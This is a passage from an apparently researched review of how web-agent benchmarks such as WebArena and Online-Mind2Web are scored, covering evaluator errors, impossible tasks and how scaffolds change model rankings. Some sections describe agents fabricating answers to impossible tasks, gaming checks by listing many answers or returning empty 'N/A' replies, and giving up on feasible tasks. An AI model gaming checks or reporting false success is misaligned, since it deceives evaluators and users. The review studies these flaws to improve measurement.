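Some models still carry on after reaching the goal. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested embodied agents, which move around and handle objects, and recorded separately whether they reached the goal and whether they reported it. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 attempts but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving. Gemini 3.1 Pro had four such failures. In *Are We There Yet?*, GPT-5 completed 431 commands only in part, and 76 of these (17.6%) had problems with stopping. This figure combines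 stopping too early, carrying on without making progress and repeating the same action.

### Recognising impossible tasks

Current models can also make the opposite mistake to GPT-4's and keep working on tasks that really are impossible. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested this with tasks that agents complete by calling software tools. They created the impossible tasks in three stages:

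1. Three strong models attempted ordinary tasks, and the researchers kept the records of successful attempts.
2. For each task, they identified the tools that every successful attempt had used.
3. They removed those tools, leaving the request itself unchanged.

This produced 1,036 tasks. Because an agent can sometimes find another way to complete a task, people checked 283 of them and confirmed that over 94% of those were impossible.

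The prompt told each of the nine models to judge whether the task was feasible before starting, and to reply with a stop signal if it lacked a necessary tool. The models still attempted between 23.5% (GPT-5.5) and 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the impossible tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempted 99.1% of those from tau-bench, the customer-service test.

A model's success rate on ordinary tasks poorly predicted whether it would stop when a task was impossible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate on the original tasks, at 59.6%, but it went ahead with 54.6% of the impossible ones. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest success rate and went ahead with 24.3%. Some models gave the correct answer without the tools they needed, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that the models had overfitted to the datasets.

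Dividing the work between a planner and an executor cut the average rate of wrongly going ahead from 54.6% to 17.5%. But this rate covers only impossible tasks, so a model that refused every task would score a perfect zero. The rate of wrongly giving up on possible tasks also matters, as WebArena's results for GPT-4 show.

*CURA* reports both kinds of error for a separate check that runs before the agent begins. The check refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no feasible ones. GPT-4 with the WebArena hint recognised a similar share of impossible tasks, 28 of 36, but also gave up on about 426 feasible ones. The check also saves money, because a correct refusal cost less than one cent on average, while an impossible task that it missed cost 37 cents and took 31 steps.

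These results come from different tasks and scaffolds, and none comes from adding or removing a hint. They suggest that current agents no longer call half of all feasible tasks impossible, at least with the prompts researchers now use. They don't show whether WebArena's sentence about impossible tasks would still lower a current model's score.

### Should a benchmark say that some tasks are impossible?

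The main argument for telling agents that some tasks may be impossible is that they need to know what kind of answer the benchmark accepts. GPT-3.5 recognised 21 impossible tasks with the hint but only three without it. It may have failed to notice that the others were impossible, or assumed that it had to produce an answer. A test that leaves this unclear partly measures how well the agent guesses the rules. Telling agents also keeps the comparison with WebArena's human testers fair.

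The argument against the hint is that users seldom warn an agent that their request might be impossible. Zhou and colleagues included these tasks to test whether agents avoid unfounded claims, and an agent that avoids them only when reminded is less trustworthy than one that needs no reminder. By this standard, GPT-4's score of 16 out of 36 without the hint is more realistic than its 28 with it. The hint also reveals that some tasks in the test may be impossible, and an agent can exploit this by answering "N/A" whenever a task looks hard.

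Researchers can remove impossible tasks instead of testing how agents handle them. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started with 623 single-site tasks from WebArena-Verified. They dropped 42 as "bad or impossible", a label that also covers vague requests, and scored their agents on the remaining 581. This makes sense for a study of whether a secure agent can still do useful work, but it removes the tasks on which the agent should admit that the request can't be met.

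Impossible tasks can also expose behaviour that ordinary tasks hide. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) argues that when a task has no valid solution, any reported success must come from an unintended shortcut. The paper is about coding agents, but its argument also applies to a web agent that invents a phone number for a shop that doesn't list one.

A reasonable compromise is to explain how to report an impossible task and to ask for evidence. Under WebArena's hint, the agent only has to believe the task is impossible. AgentOccam's version requires reasons and all the relevant information the agent has gathered, although it also uses "N/A" for tasks that need no text answer. WebArena-Verified provides status codes for reporting that a task can't be done.

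The scaffold can help supply the evidence. In Chow and colleagues' system, a program can return "not found" when a search works but has no results. If the search itself fails, because of a login problem or server error, for example, the program has to report an error, and the model can revise the program up to three times. A similar rule might stop a browsing agent from treating one failed search as proof that something doesn't exist, but this needs testing.

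Benchmarks should also report success rates on feasible and impossible tasks separately, because the overall score depends on the proportion of each. Deleting the hint lowered GPT-4's success rate by 33.3 points on impossible tasks and raised it by 4.4 points on feasible ones. If these effects were the same on other benchmarks, the hint would raise GPT-4's overall score on any benchmark where more than about 12% of the tasks were impossible. The share is 4.4% in WebArena and 10.6% in the OSWorld tasks that *AnyAct* uses.

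## How the wording of the final answer meets the evaluator

An agent that stops at the right moment still has to give an answer that the evaluator marks as correct. A prompt can therefore change the score by changing how the agent words its answer, even if the agent clicks on the same things.

### One correct answer, several verdicts

In one WebArena task, the agent must find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The reference answer is "Acadia National Park", and the evaluator requires an exact match. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) point out in *AGENTREWARDBENCH* that an agent fails this task if it gives the right park in a full sentence.

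The table applies WebArena's three comparison functions to that reply and four others. The verdicts in the first two columns follow from the functions' definitions. The last column shows what a careful model should decide, though real models vary.

| Final answer | Exact match | Required substring | Model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acadia National Park | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park. | Fail | Pass | Pass |
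| Acadia | Fail | Fail | Probably pass |
| Either Acadia National Park or Baxter State Park | Fail | Pass | Should fail |
| It is not Acadia National Park. | Fail | Pass | Should fail |

The first three replies report the same correct finding, but only the first passes all three tests. The last two don't answer the question correctly, yet they pass the substring test because they contain the required words.

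The prompt influences which of these replies an agent writes. WebArena's fax machine example suggests a short answer. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a BrowserGym agent that has a command called `send_msg_to_user`, which might encourage a full sentence. An instruction to give only the answer would counteract this.

An agent that solved all 45 of WebArena's `exact_match` tasks but always replied in full sentences would lose 5.5 points on the benchmark. If it solved only half of them, it would lose about 2.8 points, which is still more than the standard error of a typical score.

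### How often evaluators reject correct work

Lù and colleagues asked six experts to review 1,302 attempts on five benchmarks. For WebArena, they randomly sampled up to eight tasks from each combination of website and type of check, so rare combinations are overrepresented. The published percentages correspond to 78 tasks, or 76 for Llama 3.3. The table compares the experts' verdicts with those of WebArena's evaluator and of a GPT-4o judge that read a record of the whole attempt.

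| Model | Experts | WebArena's evaluator | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The experts counted 119 successes across the four models. Lù and colleagues report that 79% of the attempts WebArena's evaluator accepted were real successes. These figures imply that the evaluator accepted 64 of the 119 successes and rejected 55, so about 24% of its failure verdicts were wrong.

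These errors did not affect all models equally. Claude's total was 19 tasks lower under the evaluator than under the experts, while Qwen's was three lower. GPT-4o beat Qwen by seven tasks according to the experts but lost by three according to the evaluator. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, but the order changed only because of the scoring, since the experts and the evaluator scored the same attempts. Exact matching would hurt Claude more if it tends to write fuller answers, but these totals can't show whether that was the reason.

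Dong, Ma and colleagues audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026). They sampled the WebArena attempts at random from each agent's failures in the collection published by Lù and colleagues, balancing the numbers between agents. Five of the 23 WebArena verdicts (22%) were wrong, all because the evaluator rejected acceptable answers. In one case, the agent had correctly listed which five of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book.

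With only 23 attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 42%. The estimate is close to the 24% from the experts' labels, so two sets of reviewers found errors at similar rates. This agreement is not independent confirmation, though, because both figures come from the same collection.

Dong and colleagues had two language models label every attempt. Two groups of people then checked 104 attempts, including all those on which the models disagreed. Without screenshots, one model found 8 wrongly rejected attempts instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. An audit that relies on text records alone may therefore miss many of the evaluator's mistakes.

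Miyai and colleagues built WebChoreArena, a benchmark of 532 laborious tasks on WebArena's websites. They also looked for faulty tasks in the original WebArena to find out how high a score it allowed. Of the 684 tasks that don't use the map, they reviewed the 229 that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had all failed with the BrowserGym agent. They found annotation errors in 75 of these and evaluation problems in another 59.

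These 134 tasks make up 59% of those reviewed and 20% of the 684. The 59% is a poor guide to failures in general, because a task that three different models fail is especially likely to be faulty. The 20% may be too low, since Miyai and colleagues did not review tasks that at least one model had passed. They conclude that scores on the original benchmark would stop rising at around 80%.

Better wording can't fix most annotation errors. In one task, the agent must buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The reference answer is that the website can't sort by rating and the category has too many products. An agent that bought a product with a 100% rating therefore failed, and describing the purchase differently would not have changed the result.

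The 59 evaluation problems make up 8.6% of the 684 tasks. Common examples are tasks that require an exact string without telling the agent to return only that string, and tasks in which a model compares answers whose format nobody specified. On many of these 59 tasks, a sentence about format in the prompt could turn a failure into a success. In WebChoreArena, Miyai and colleagues put such sentences in the tasks themselves, for example "Provide only the answer without any additional words," so every agent receives the same instruction, whatever its scaffold's prompt contains.

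### Corrected scores on WebArena-Lite

The October 2026 review by Gan and colleagues covers all 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite. They ran GPT-5.5 in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without written guidance in the prompt, and then reviewed every failure.

They changed a failure to a success only if the recorded pages or the final answer supported the change. They accepted equivalent formats, harmless extra text and, if the task hadn't specified an order, items in a different order. They did not accept half-finished forms or claims that appeared only in the agent's notes.

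| Setting | Original score | Corrected score | Failures overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, no guidance | 49 (29.70%) | 58 (35.15%) | 9 of 116 |
| 15 steps, guidance | 49 (29.70%) | 61 (36.97%) | 12 of 116 |
| 25 steps, no guidance | 43 (26.06%) | 57 (34.55%) | 14 of 122 |
| 25 steps, guidance | 51 (30.91%) | 63 (38.18%) | 12 of 114 |

The reviewers overturned between 8% and 11% of the failures, about half the rate in the other two studies. The model, the tasks and the review rules all differed, so it's hard to say why.

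The corrections also changed the apparent effects of the prompt and the step limit. With 15 steps, the guidance didn't change the original score but raised the corrected score by three tasks. Without guidance, raising the limit from 15 steps to 25 seemed to lower the original score by six tasks but the corrected score by only one. All these differences could be due to chance, but they show that evaluator errors don't necessarily cancel out when researchers compare two versions of an agent.

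Because Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures, their corrections could only raise the scores. Dong and colleagues also sampled only failures, so neither study shows how often WebArena accepts wrong answers.

### Wrong answers that pass

According to the published figures, WebArena's evaluator accepted 17 attempts that experts labeled as failures, or 21% of the attempts it accepted.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe a wrong answer that was counted as a success. The task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard University and then drive to Boston's Logan airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. The agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which makes 53 minutes, and the model judge accepted this.

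The wording may have helped the agent here. It gave two durations and no total, so the judge had to add them up before it could detect the mistake. If the agent had written "53 minutes", the difference from 63 would have been obvious.

Zhu and colleagues found two other weaknesses. An agent can pass the substring test by listing many possible answers. The model judge also accepted an empty reply when the reference was "N/A", so an agent could pass impossible tasks by returning nothing, whether or not its prompt included the infeasibility hint. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's flaws inflate scores by 1.4–5.2%.

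Relying more on model judges would not necessarily solve these problems. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges that assessed whole attempts, and at least 30% of the attempts each judge accepted were failures. In one case from VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with images, the task was to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart, announced that it had found it and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

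WebArena's `fuzzy_match` only compares a short answer with a reference, which is easier. Miyai and colleagues checked 72 of its judgments on WebChoreArena and agreed with 70. In the other two, the agent had used a common abbreviation instead of a product's official name. But WebChoreArena's tasks specify the answer format more clearly than WebArena's, so `fuzzy_match` may be less reliable on WebArena.

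### WebArena Verified's structured replies

*WebArena Verified* tries to remove the ambiguity by requiring a reply in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* describes four fields:

- `task_type` says whether the agent retrieved information, changed something or navigated to a page.
- `status` reports success or a specific error, such as "not found" or "permission denied". These codes replace the single answer "N/A".
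- `retrieved_data` contains the results if the task asked for information.
- `error_details` explains what went wrong if the agent did not succeed.

In ServiceNow's example, the task is to count the successful orders for each month from January to May 2023. The agent returns the five months with their counts, but writes the months inconsistently as "Jan", "Feb", "March", "April" and "May". The evaluator treats these as months, converts them all to full names in lower case, and compares the result with the reference. It has similar rules for dates, currencies, web addresses and coordinates. It doesn't use a language model, so the same reply always gets the same verdict.

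The separate data field also deals with the sentence about Acadia, because the agent has an obvious place to put the name alone. Type rules help less with shortened names, because converting dates and currencies doesn't help the evaluator match "Acadia" to "Acadia National Park".

The evaluator checks the agent's actions using a record of the browser's network requests. In the original benchmark, an agent could pass some information tasks by reaching the right page without reporting the information. WebArena-Verified marks such an attempt as failed because the reply must also have the right task type. Researchers can rescore saved attempts without running the websites again.

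*WebArena Verified* reports about 11% fewer false negatives (correct attempts that the evaluator rejects) for the baseline agent. If this is a relative reduction, then for every 100 correct attempts the old evaluator rejected, the new one would still reject about 89. The figure comes from a single agent, and the benefit for others would depend on how they phrase their answers.

### Does the schema create a new format test?

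One objection is that the JSON schema replaces one test of formatting with another. An agent could find all five monthly counts and still fail because it left out a bracket or put the data in the wrong field.

ServiceNow replies that modern language models rarely have trouble producing valid JSON. The WebArena-Pro records partly support this, since structured calls from strong models almost never failed there. However, Gan and colleagues attributed nine of the 102 GPT-5.5 failures they analysed to invalid action formats. Those agents used a custom text command rather than JSON, so the result doesn't contradict ServiceNow, but it shows that a strong model can still fail because of syntax.

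Valid JSON is also not enough to pass. One WebArena-Verified task tells the agent to open its to-do page. An agent that opens the page, reads out the items and labels its work "retrieve" instead of "navigate" fails the check on the task type, even though its JSON is valid and the right page is on the screen. ServiceNow considers this check useful because the label shows whether the agent understood the request. The label would make no difference to a user who only wanted to see the page.

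The stronger argument for the schema is that it states the required format explicitly. Zhu and colleagues say that breaking a stated format is a real failure, since users often specify formats too. By contrast, an agent that answers the Acadia question in a sentence breaks a rule the task never mentioned.

The prompt still matters because the scaffold has to supply the instructions about the schema. The task files that ServiceNow's software exports for agents contain the request, the starting address and some identifiers, but not these instructions. A team that explains clearly when to use each status code could score higher than one that only lists the field names. Giving every agent the same explanation would remove this difference.

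### How Surfer 2 changed the test

Other teams have modified WebArena's scoring. *Surfer 2* corrected 71 tasks, almost 9% of the benchmark, before reporting a score of 69.6%. It also changed the evaluator, which can now check the final web address, look for required content on the page, and take a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges on whether the output is correct.

Both changes are reasonable, because correcting a wrong reference answer makes the test more accurate and a model judge can accept a correct answer written as a full sentence. The developers used a vote because they had found that a judge's verdicts varied even at temperature 0.

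Voting corrects most random errors. If five judges were each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But five copies of one model are likely to misunderstand the same answers, so wording that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others and make the majority wrong. *Surfer 2* puts the error rate of model-based evaluation at 5–10%.

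Because of these changes, the 69.6% is not directly comparable with a score from the original evaluator. The same attempts could score differently under the two evaluators, because some tasks have new correct answers and the judges accept phrasings that exact matching rejects. The agent also had starting prompts for each category of task, so a comparison with another agent would mix differences in browsing, prompting and scoring.

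The task corrections added only about 2 points to Surfer 2's score, but it is unclear how much the five judges added. A new judge can have a large effect. In the study by Lù and colleagues, replacing WebArena's evaluator with a GPT-4o judge raised the four models' scores by between 9 and 33 points on the same attempts. Surfer 2's gain may have been much smaller, because the judge in that study read whole attempts and the sample was unusual. Measuring the gain would require scoring Surfer 2's saved attempts with both evaluators.

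The same problem affects other high scores. Oyamada and colleagues had people check the automatic verdicts behind their 75.7% score, so their lead over Surfer 2 also reflects a different way of scoring. Scores reported under the same benchmark name may even come from different sets of tasks. The Hard subset of WebArena-Verified has 137 tasks in the paper and 258 in ServiceNow's documentation. ServiceNow's software saves a version number and checksums (short codes that change if the files do) with each result, so readers can confirm that two agents faced the same tasks and the same evaluator.

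## When a change of scaffold changes which model looks best

A comparison of two models can be misleading even when their agents are tested on the same tasks with the same evaluator. If one model does better in one scaffold and the other does better in a different scaffold, which model looks best depends on the scaffold the tester chooses.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project at Princeton University, provides a direct test of whether the scaffold changes which model looks best at web browsing. Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their models in two scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites. The scaffolds were SeeAct, which chooses its actions by analysing screenshots, and Browser-Use, which controls the browser through the Playwright software library.

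### Ten models in two scaffolds

The leaderboard's results page, *Online Mind2Web*, lists 22 scores. Ten models appear with both scaffolds, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. The last column is the SeeAct score minus the Browser-Use score, in percentage points.

| Model and reasoning setting | SeeAct | Browser-Use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium | 42.3% | 32.0% | +10.3 |
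| o3, medium | 39.0% | 29.0% | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 40.0% | −3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high | 36.7% | 39.3% | −2.7 |
| o4-mini, high | 32.0% | 20.0% | +12.0 |
| o4-mini, low | 31.7% | 18.3% | +13.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% | 36.3% | −6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 30.3% | 39.3% | −9.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 38.3% | −10.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | 29.0% | −2.3 |

The ten models rank very differently with SeeAct than with Browser-Use, although neither scaffold is clearly better overall. The models average 33.4% with SeeAct and 32.2% with Browser-Use. GPT-5 comes first with SeeAct and sixth with Browser-Use. OpenAI's o3 beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 10.7 points with SeeAct and loses to it by 9.3 points with Browser-Use, and both gaps are more than two standard errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash is last with SeeAct but beats both versions of o4-mini with Browser-Use.

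The ten models form 45 pairs. The models' order reverses between scaffolds in 19 pairs and stays the same in 22, and in the other four the models tie in one of the scaffolds. Some of the smaller reversals are probably luck, because each score comes from a single run and the websites may have changed between runs.

Eighteen of the 19 reversals involve GPT-5, o3 or one of the two o4-mini settings. These are all reasoning models from OpenAI, and they score 10 to 13 points lower with Browser-Use than with the other scaffold. The other six models rank in the same order with both scaffolds, except that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet change places.

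Kapoor and colleagues report that Claude models do better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models do better with SeeAct, although GPT-4.1 is an exception. They don't explain the difference, but one possible cause is a software mismatch. They describe how several scaffolds broke and needed repair after OpenAI stopped accepting a particular setting for o3 and o4-mini. A subtler mismatch could lower a score without stopping the run.

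However, Browser-Use can't be bad for these models in general. On AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web research tasks, o3 scored 38.8% with Browser-Use, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 16.7%. That test had just 33 tasks, but it suggests the best model for a scaffold also depends on the kind of task.

The choice of scaffold also affected cost. According to the leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 with Browser-Use and $246 with SeeAct, while GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 and had the highest score of all. These cost figures are unreliable. According to a warning posted on the leaderboard on October 5, 2026, its software had counted some model responses twice, which exactly doubled the reported costs of the affected models and left the others unchanged. No corrected figures are available yet. The ninefold gap between Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use and GPT-5 with SeeAct could therefore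 be as small as about fivefold or as large as about eighteenfold. The warning doesn't concern the success rates.

### Splitting a score into task, model and scaffold

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used the leaderboard's data to measure how far a ranking of models depends on the scaffold. Their method has four steps:

1. They record each attempt as a success or a failure, along with its task, model and scaffold.
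2. They fit a statistical model in which the chance of success depends on how easy the task is, how good the model is and how good the scaffold is. It also includes three interactions. For example, a model may be unusually good at a particular task, or work unusually well in a particular scaffold.
3. They estimate how much each of these effects varies. If models differ a lot in general ability, the variance for models is large.
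4. They decide what they want to rank, and calculate what share of the relevant variance belongs to it. This share is the reliability of the ranking.

For a ranking of models, the formula is:

R = V_M / (V_M + V_TM/t + V_MS/s + V_E/(t × s))

- R is the reliability, from 0 to 1.
- V_M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds.
- V_TM is the variance of the task–model interaction, meaning how much a model's relative strength changes from task to task.
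- V_MS is the variance of the model–scaffold interaction, meaning how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold.
- V_E is the remaining variance, which includes luck. It has a fixed value of π²/3, or about 3.29, because the calculation uses the logarithm of the odds of success instead of percentages.
- t is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds.

The formula omits the scaffold's general effect because a scaffold that helped every model equally would raise all the scores without changing the models' order.

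On Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate the reliability of the model ranking at 0.148. This reliability is the square of a correlation, so a model's measured standing correlates with its underlying standing at only about 0.38. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability to only 0.153.

A rough calculation shows why adding tasks helps little. The average estimates for this benchmark put V_M at 0.9% of all the variance, V_TM at 2.3%, V_MS at 2.9% and V_E at 31.9%. With 300 tasks and one scaffold, V_TM/t and V_E/(t × s) together shrink to about 0.1%, while V_MS/s stays at 2.9%. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.23. More tasks could remove only the remaining 0.1%, which would raise reliability to at most 0.24. Testing every model in ten scaffolds would shrink V_MS/s to 0.29% and raise reliability to about 0.74. These results are higher than the published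 ones because they use average variances, while the published figures are medians over many plausible sets of variances. Both methods give a similar comparison between adding tasks and adding scaffolds.

### Inter-scaffold reliability

Hardy and colleagues also introduced a measure called inter-scaffold reliability. It treats two scaffolds like two examiners who mark the same candidates, and measures how far they put the models in the same order:

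I = (V_M + V_TM/t) / (V_M + V_TM/t + V_MS + V_E/t)

Here, the task–model interaction counts as part of the agreement because both scaffolds are tested on the same tasks. A value of 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order under both scaffolds.

For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between the scaffolds is 0.151, the lowest of the nine benchmarks studied. The 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no agreement to a moderate amount.

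The scaffolds also seem to differ in which tasks they make easier. The interaction between task and scaffold accounts for 16.3% of the variance on Online-Mind2Web, about seven times as much as the interaction between task and model. This fits the leaderboard's averages, since SeeAct and Browser-Use could score nearly the same overall by succeeding on different tasks.

### Why the same leaderboard can be reliable and unreliable

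Ranking complete agents instead of models, with each combination of a model and a scaffold as a separate entry, gives very different results. Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of at least 0.935 for such rankings on all nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Ranking of models | With unlimited tasks | Ranking of complete agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Web | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |
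| AssistantBench | Web | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| GAIA | Web | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| USACO | Programming contests | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Software repair | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| tau-bench Airline | Customer service | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Scientific data analysis | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
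| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing research | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |

Both sets of figures can be true because they measure different things. A good match between a model and its scaffold is a real advantage in a comparison of complete agents, but it distorts a comparison of models because the advantage might disappear in another scaffold. The leaderboard is therefore much more reliable for a company choosing between GPT-5 with SeeAct and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SeeAct than for one choosing a model for its own scaffold.

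The web results cover 13 models but only two scaffolds, and not every model ran in both. Comparing two scaffolds can show that a ranking can change, but it gives little evidence of how the ranking would change across all the scaffolds in use. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that their results for individual benchmarks are weaker for this reason. High costs help explain why testers use so few scaffolds. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online-Mind2Web because they expected the runs to cost about $20,000.

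The statistical method may also overstate the amount of independent evidence, because it treats every reasoning setting as a separate model and assumes that each model's match with a scaffold is independent of the others. But the four OpenAI reasoning settings all shifted in the same direction by a similar amount, which suggests a common cause. If so, the low figure for Online-Mind2Web may largely reflect one incompatibility.

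Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If they are all about equally good, V_M is small and even a well-designed benchmark will rank them unreliably. Adding much weaker models would raise the reliability without any change to the tasks.

### Evidence for more stable rankings

Ndzomga (2026) found that rank order stayed stable across scaffolds, and a 2026 study of coding agents found that pass rates differed by only 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. A difference of that size could easily reverse the order of two models that are 3 points apart, unless both scores changed by about the same amount, but it would not affect the ranking of models that are 20 points apart.

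Hardy and colleagues also found that the scaffold matters much less on some benchmarks than on Online-Mind2Web. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce the results of published research from its code, inter-scaffold reliability is 0.852 (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947).

Two scaffolds can rank models in much the same order and still put different models first. On the 45 papers in CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.1 came first in a scaffold built for the benchmark, with 51.1%. In a general-purpose scaffold it scored 35.6%, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning at 37.8%. GPT-5 fell from 26.7% to 11.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 2.2-point lead amounts to a single paper, so the change at the top could be luck.

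Some differences between models also appear to persist across scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues used data from all nine benchmarks to estimate each model's general ability, with the effects of task and scaffold removed. The resulting ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.789 with results from four other agent benchmarks, compared with 0.463 for a simple average of the leaderboard scores. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but a positive correlation with outside results would be surprising if scaffolds alone determined how models rank.

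Model rankings can stay stable across web-browsing scaffolds too, at least when the models are far apart in ability. When Lou and colleagues tested three scaffolds, GPT-5 always beat GPT-5-mini, which always beat GPT-5-nano. GPT-4-Turbo stayed ahead of Gemini-1.5-Flash at every stage of AgentOccam's development. The reversals on Online-Mind2Web mostly involve models from different companies, whose training may have suited them to different kinds of pages and commands.

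Results from coding are only indirect evidence about browsing. A coding agent mostly reads and writes text, so there are fewer choices in how its scaffold presents the task. A web scaffold also has to represent pages and turn replies into clicks, so two web scaffolds can differ in more ways that affect a particular model. The data partly support this. The three web benchmarks have the lowest reliabilities for ranking models, and in WebArena-Pro a change of scaffold raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 18.7 points, more than twice the largest difference in the coding study.

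### An older scaffold holds its own

Newer scaffolds are not necessarily better, even with the same model. Xue and colleagues tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web. At least two people judged each attempt, and a third settled any disagreement. Every agent started on the relevant website and was told not to use Google Search. The table also shows the scores that three versions of an automatic judge, WebJudge, gave to the same attempts.

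| Agent | Human judges | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini | WebJudge-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% | 28.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% | 24.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% | 48.7% |
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% | 59.0% |

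SeeAct, released in early 2024, was the oldest design in the test, but it did as well as three newer agents. SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E all ran on the same version of GPT-4o with a limit of 25 steps, so comparing them is close to a pure comparison of scaffolds. Their human-judged scores differ by at most 2.7 points, which is less than the standard error of the difference.

The largest clear gain came with a newer model. Claude Computer Use 3.7 scored 27 points higher than version 3.5 when Xue and colleagues ran both through the same software. A strong enough improvement in the model can outweigh any difference between scaffolds that either study found, even though some of the leaderboard's rankings reversed when the scaffold changed.

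SeeAct and Browser-Use score similarly with GPT-4o, but on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard they differ by 10 points or more with five of the ten models. A tester who had used only GPT-4o would have concluded that the choice between them didn't matter, which is wrong for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Scores also depended on the judge. Browser Use scored from 24.3% to 40.1% on the same attempts. Among the three agents that used GPT-4o, it ranked first by a small margin when GPT-4o was the judge and last when o4-mini was. These reversals are within the margin of error for a sample of 300 tasks, but a reader who saw only one judge's ranking would not know about them.

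### Scores that builders report for their own agents

The best score on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's web page, 42.3%, is far below many scores that developers have published for the same benchmark. Google DeepMind reported 69.0% for its Gemini 2.5 computer-use model, and Lu and colleagues reported 83.4% to 88.1% for three agents built on GPT-5.4. *BrowserForge* (2026), a paper on training browser agents, lists 78.7% for an agent called Navigator.

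Newer models explain part of the gap. The leaderboard's maintainers have stopped adding models so they can concentrate on measuring reliability, and the newest model on its Online-Mind2Web page is GPT-5, from August 2025. The scaffolds and judges differ too. Google DeepMind used its own instructions and human raters, while Lu and colleagues used an automatic judge and let two of their three agents write programs. Nobody has run these agents under common conditions, so we can't tell how many of the extra points come from each difference.

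Putting such scores in one table doesn't make them comparable. The table in *BrowserForge* lists WebJudge-7B as the judge for all its scores, but its 30.0% for Browser-Use is the human judges' figure from the test by Xue and colleagues. WebJudge-7B gave the same agent 24.3%. The table's 69.0% for Gemini also equals the score from Google DeepMind's human raters, so the table probably mixes scores from at least two kinds of judge.

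Whether a small model beats GPT-5 on these tasks can depend on the scaffold. In the main comparison in *BrowserForge*, the paper's own 9-billion-parameter model, trained on browsing data, completed 38.0% of the tasks, while GPT-5 completed 33.3% with UGround, a tool for locating elements on a screenshot. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, GPT-5 scored 32.0% with Browser-Use, which would also put it behind the small model, but 42.3% with SeeAct, which would put it ahead. These comparisons don't account for any difference between the judges.

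A change of benchmark can widen such gaps further. Browser Use's developers reported a success rate close to 90% on WebVoyager, three times the score human judges gave it on Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's tasks are easier, and the simple search agent solved 51% of a sample of them but only 22% on Online-Mind2Web. The developers also used WebVoyager's own automatic judge. When Xue and colleagues applied that judge to Browser Use's attempts on Online-Mind2Web, with GPT-4o as the model, it agreed with people only 71.3% of the time. They found that it often accepted false statements in the agents' final replies as true.

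### How much of the scaffold effect comes from the prompt?

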